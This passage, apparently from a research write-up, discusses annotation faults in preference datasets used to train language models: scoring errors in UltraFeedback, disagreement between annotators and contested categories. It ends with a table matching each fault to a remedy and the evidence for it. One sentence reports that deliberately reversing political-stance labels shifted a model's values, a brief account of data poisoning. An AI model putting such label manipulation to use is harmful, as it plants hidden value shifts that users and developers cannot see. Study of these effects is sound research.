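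The scores hardly changed, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the errors. UltraFeedback has about 61,000 prompts, so 2,000 errors could have changed the preferred answer for at most about 3% of them. Nearly all the changes in preferred answers must have come from the new way of choosing them. Many may have involved answers of similar quality, which would explain the small effect. Ivison and colleagues also compared overall scores with average aspect ratings and found little difference, with safety scores of 92.1 and 91.9.

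*UltraFeedback* (2023) had already reported that a reward model trained on the overall scores did worse on one of four test sets than one trained on the aspect ratings. One suggested reason is that GPT-4 gave overall scores to answers one at a time but rated aspects for all four answers together, and rating them together may have kept its standards more consistent. The scoring fault could also have contributed.

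To measure the fault's effect, researchers would have to repair only the 2,000 scores and train the same model again. The effect might well be small, because the model could still have learned to avoid bad answers of this kind if most of them kept their low scores.

### Which remedy fits which fault

Correction suits label errors, provided that annotators have the information to recognise them. Soft labels, distributional rewards and juries suit disagreement, because they don't require one side to be wrong. Neither approach sets the boundary of a contested category, so developers have to state a principle, rate separate aspects or decide whose judgement counts. Muhumuza and colleagues recommend replacing the choice between "hate speech" and "offensive" with a scale of harm, which would record people's judgements in more detail but leave moderators to set the threshold.

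| Fault | Suitable remedy | Evidence that it changes a model |
|---|---|---|
| Label error | Correction by informed annotators | Better reward models and higher answer quality in Liu and colleagues' tests |
| Disagreement | Soft labels, distributional rewards or juries | Lower confidence on disputed posts in Muhumuza and colleagues' test. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity more than majority voting in Ali and colleagues' experiment |
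| Contested category | Stated principles, separate aspects or an explicit choice of judges | Small differences when Ali and colleagues changed whose ratings they used |

Only Ali and colleagues' experiment measured a change in behaviour that comes close to values, and it measured toxicity, which is just one part of them. The clearest shifts in values came when Bhatia and colleagues deliberately reversed labels on political stances. Their result shows that labels can shift a model's values, but it didn't involve repairing a real dataset. Researchers could easily make a first check of existing repairs by asking Notus and Zephyr, which are both public, the 550 questions from *Value Drifts* and comparing the answers.
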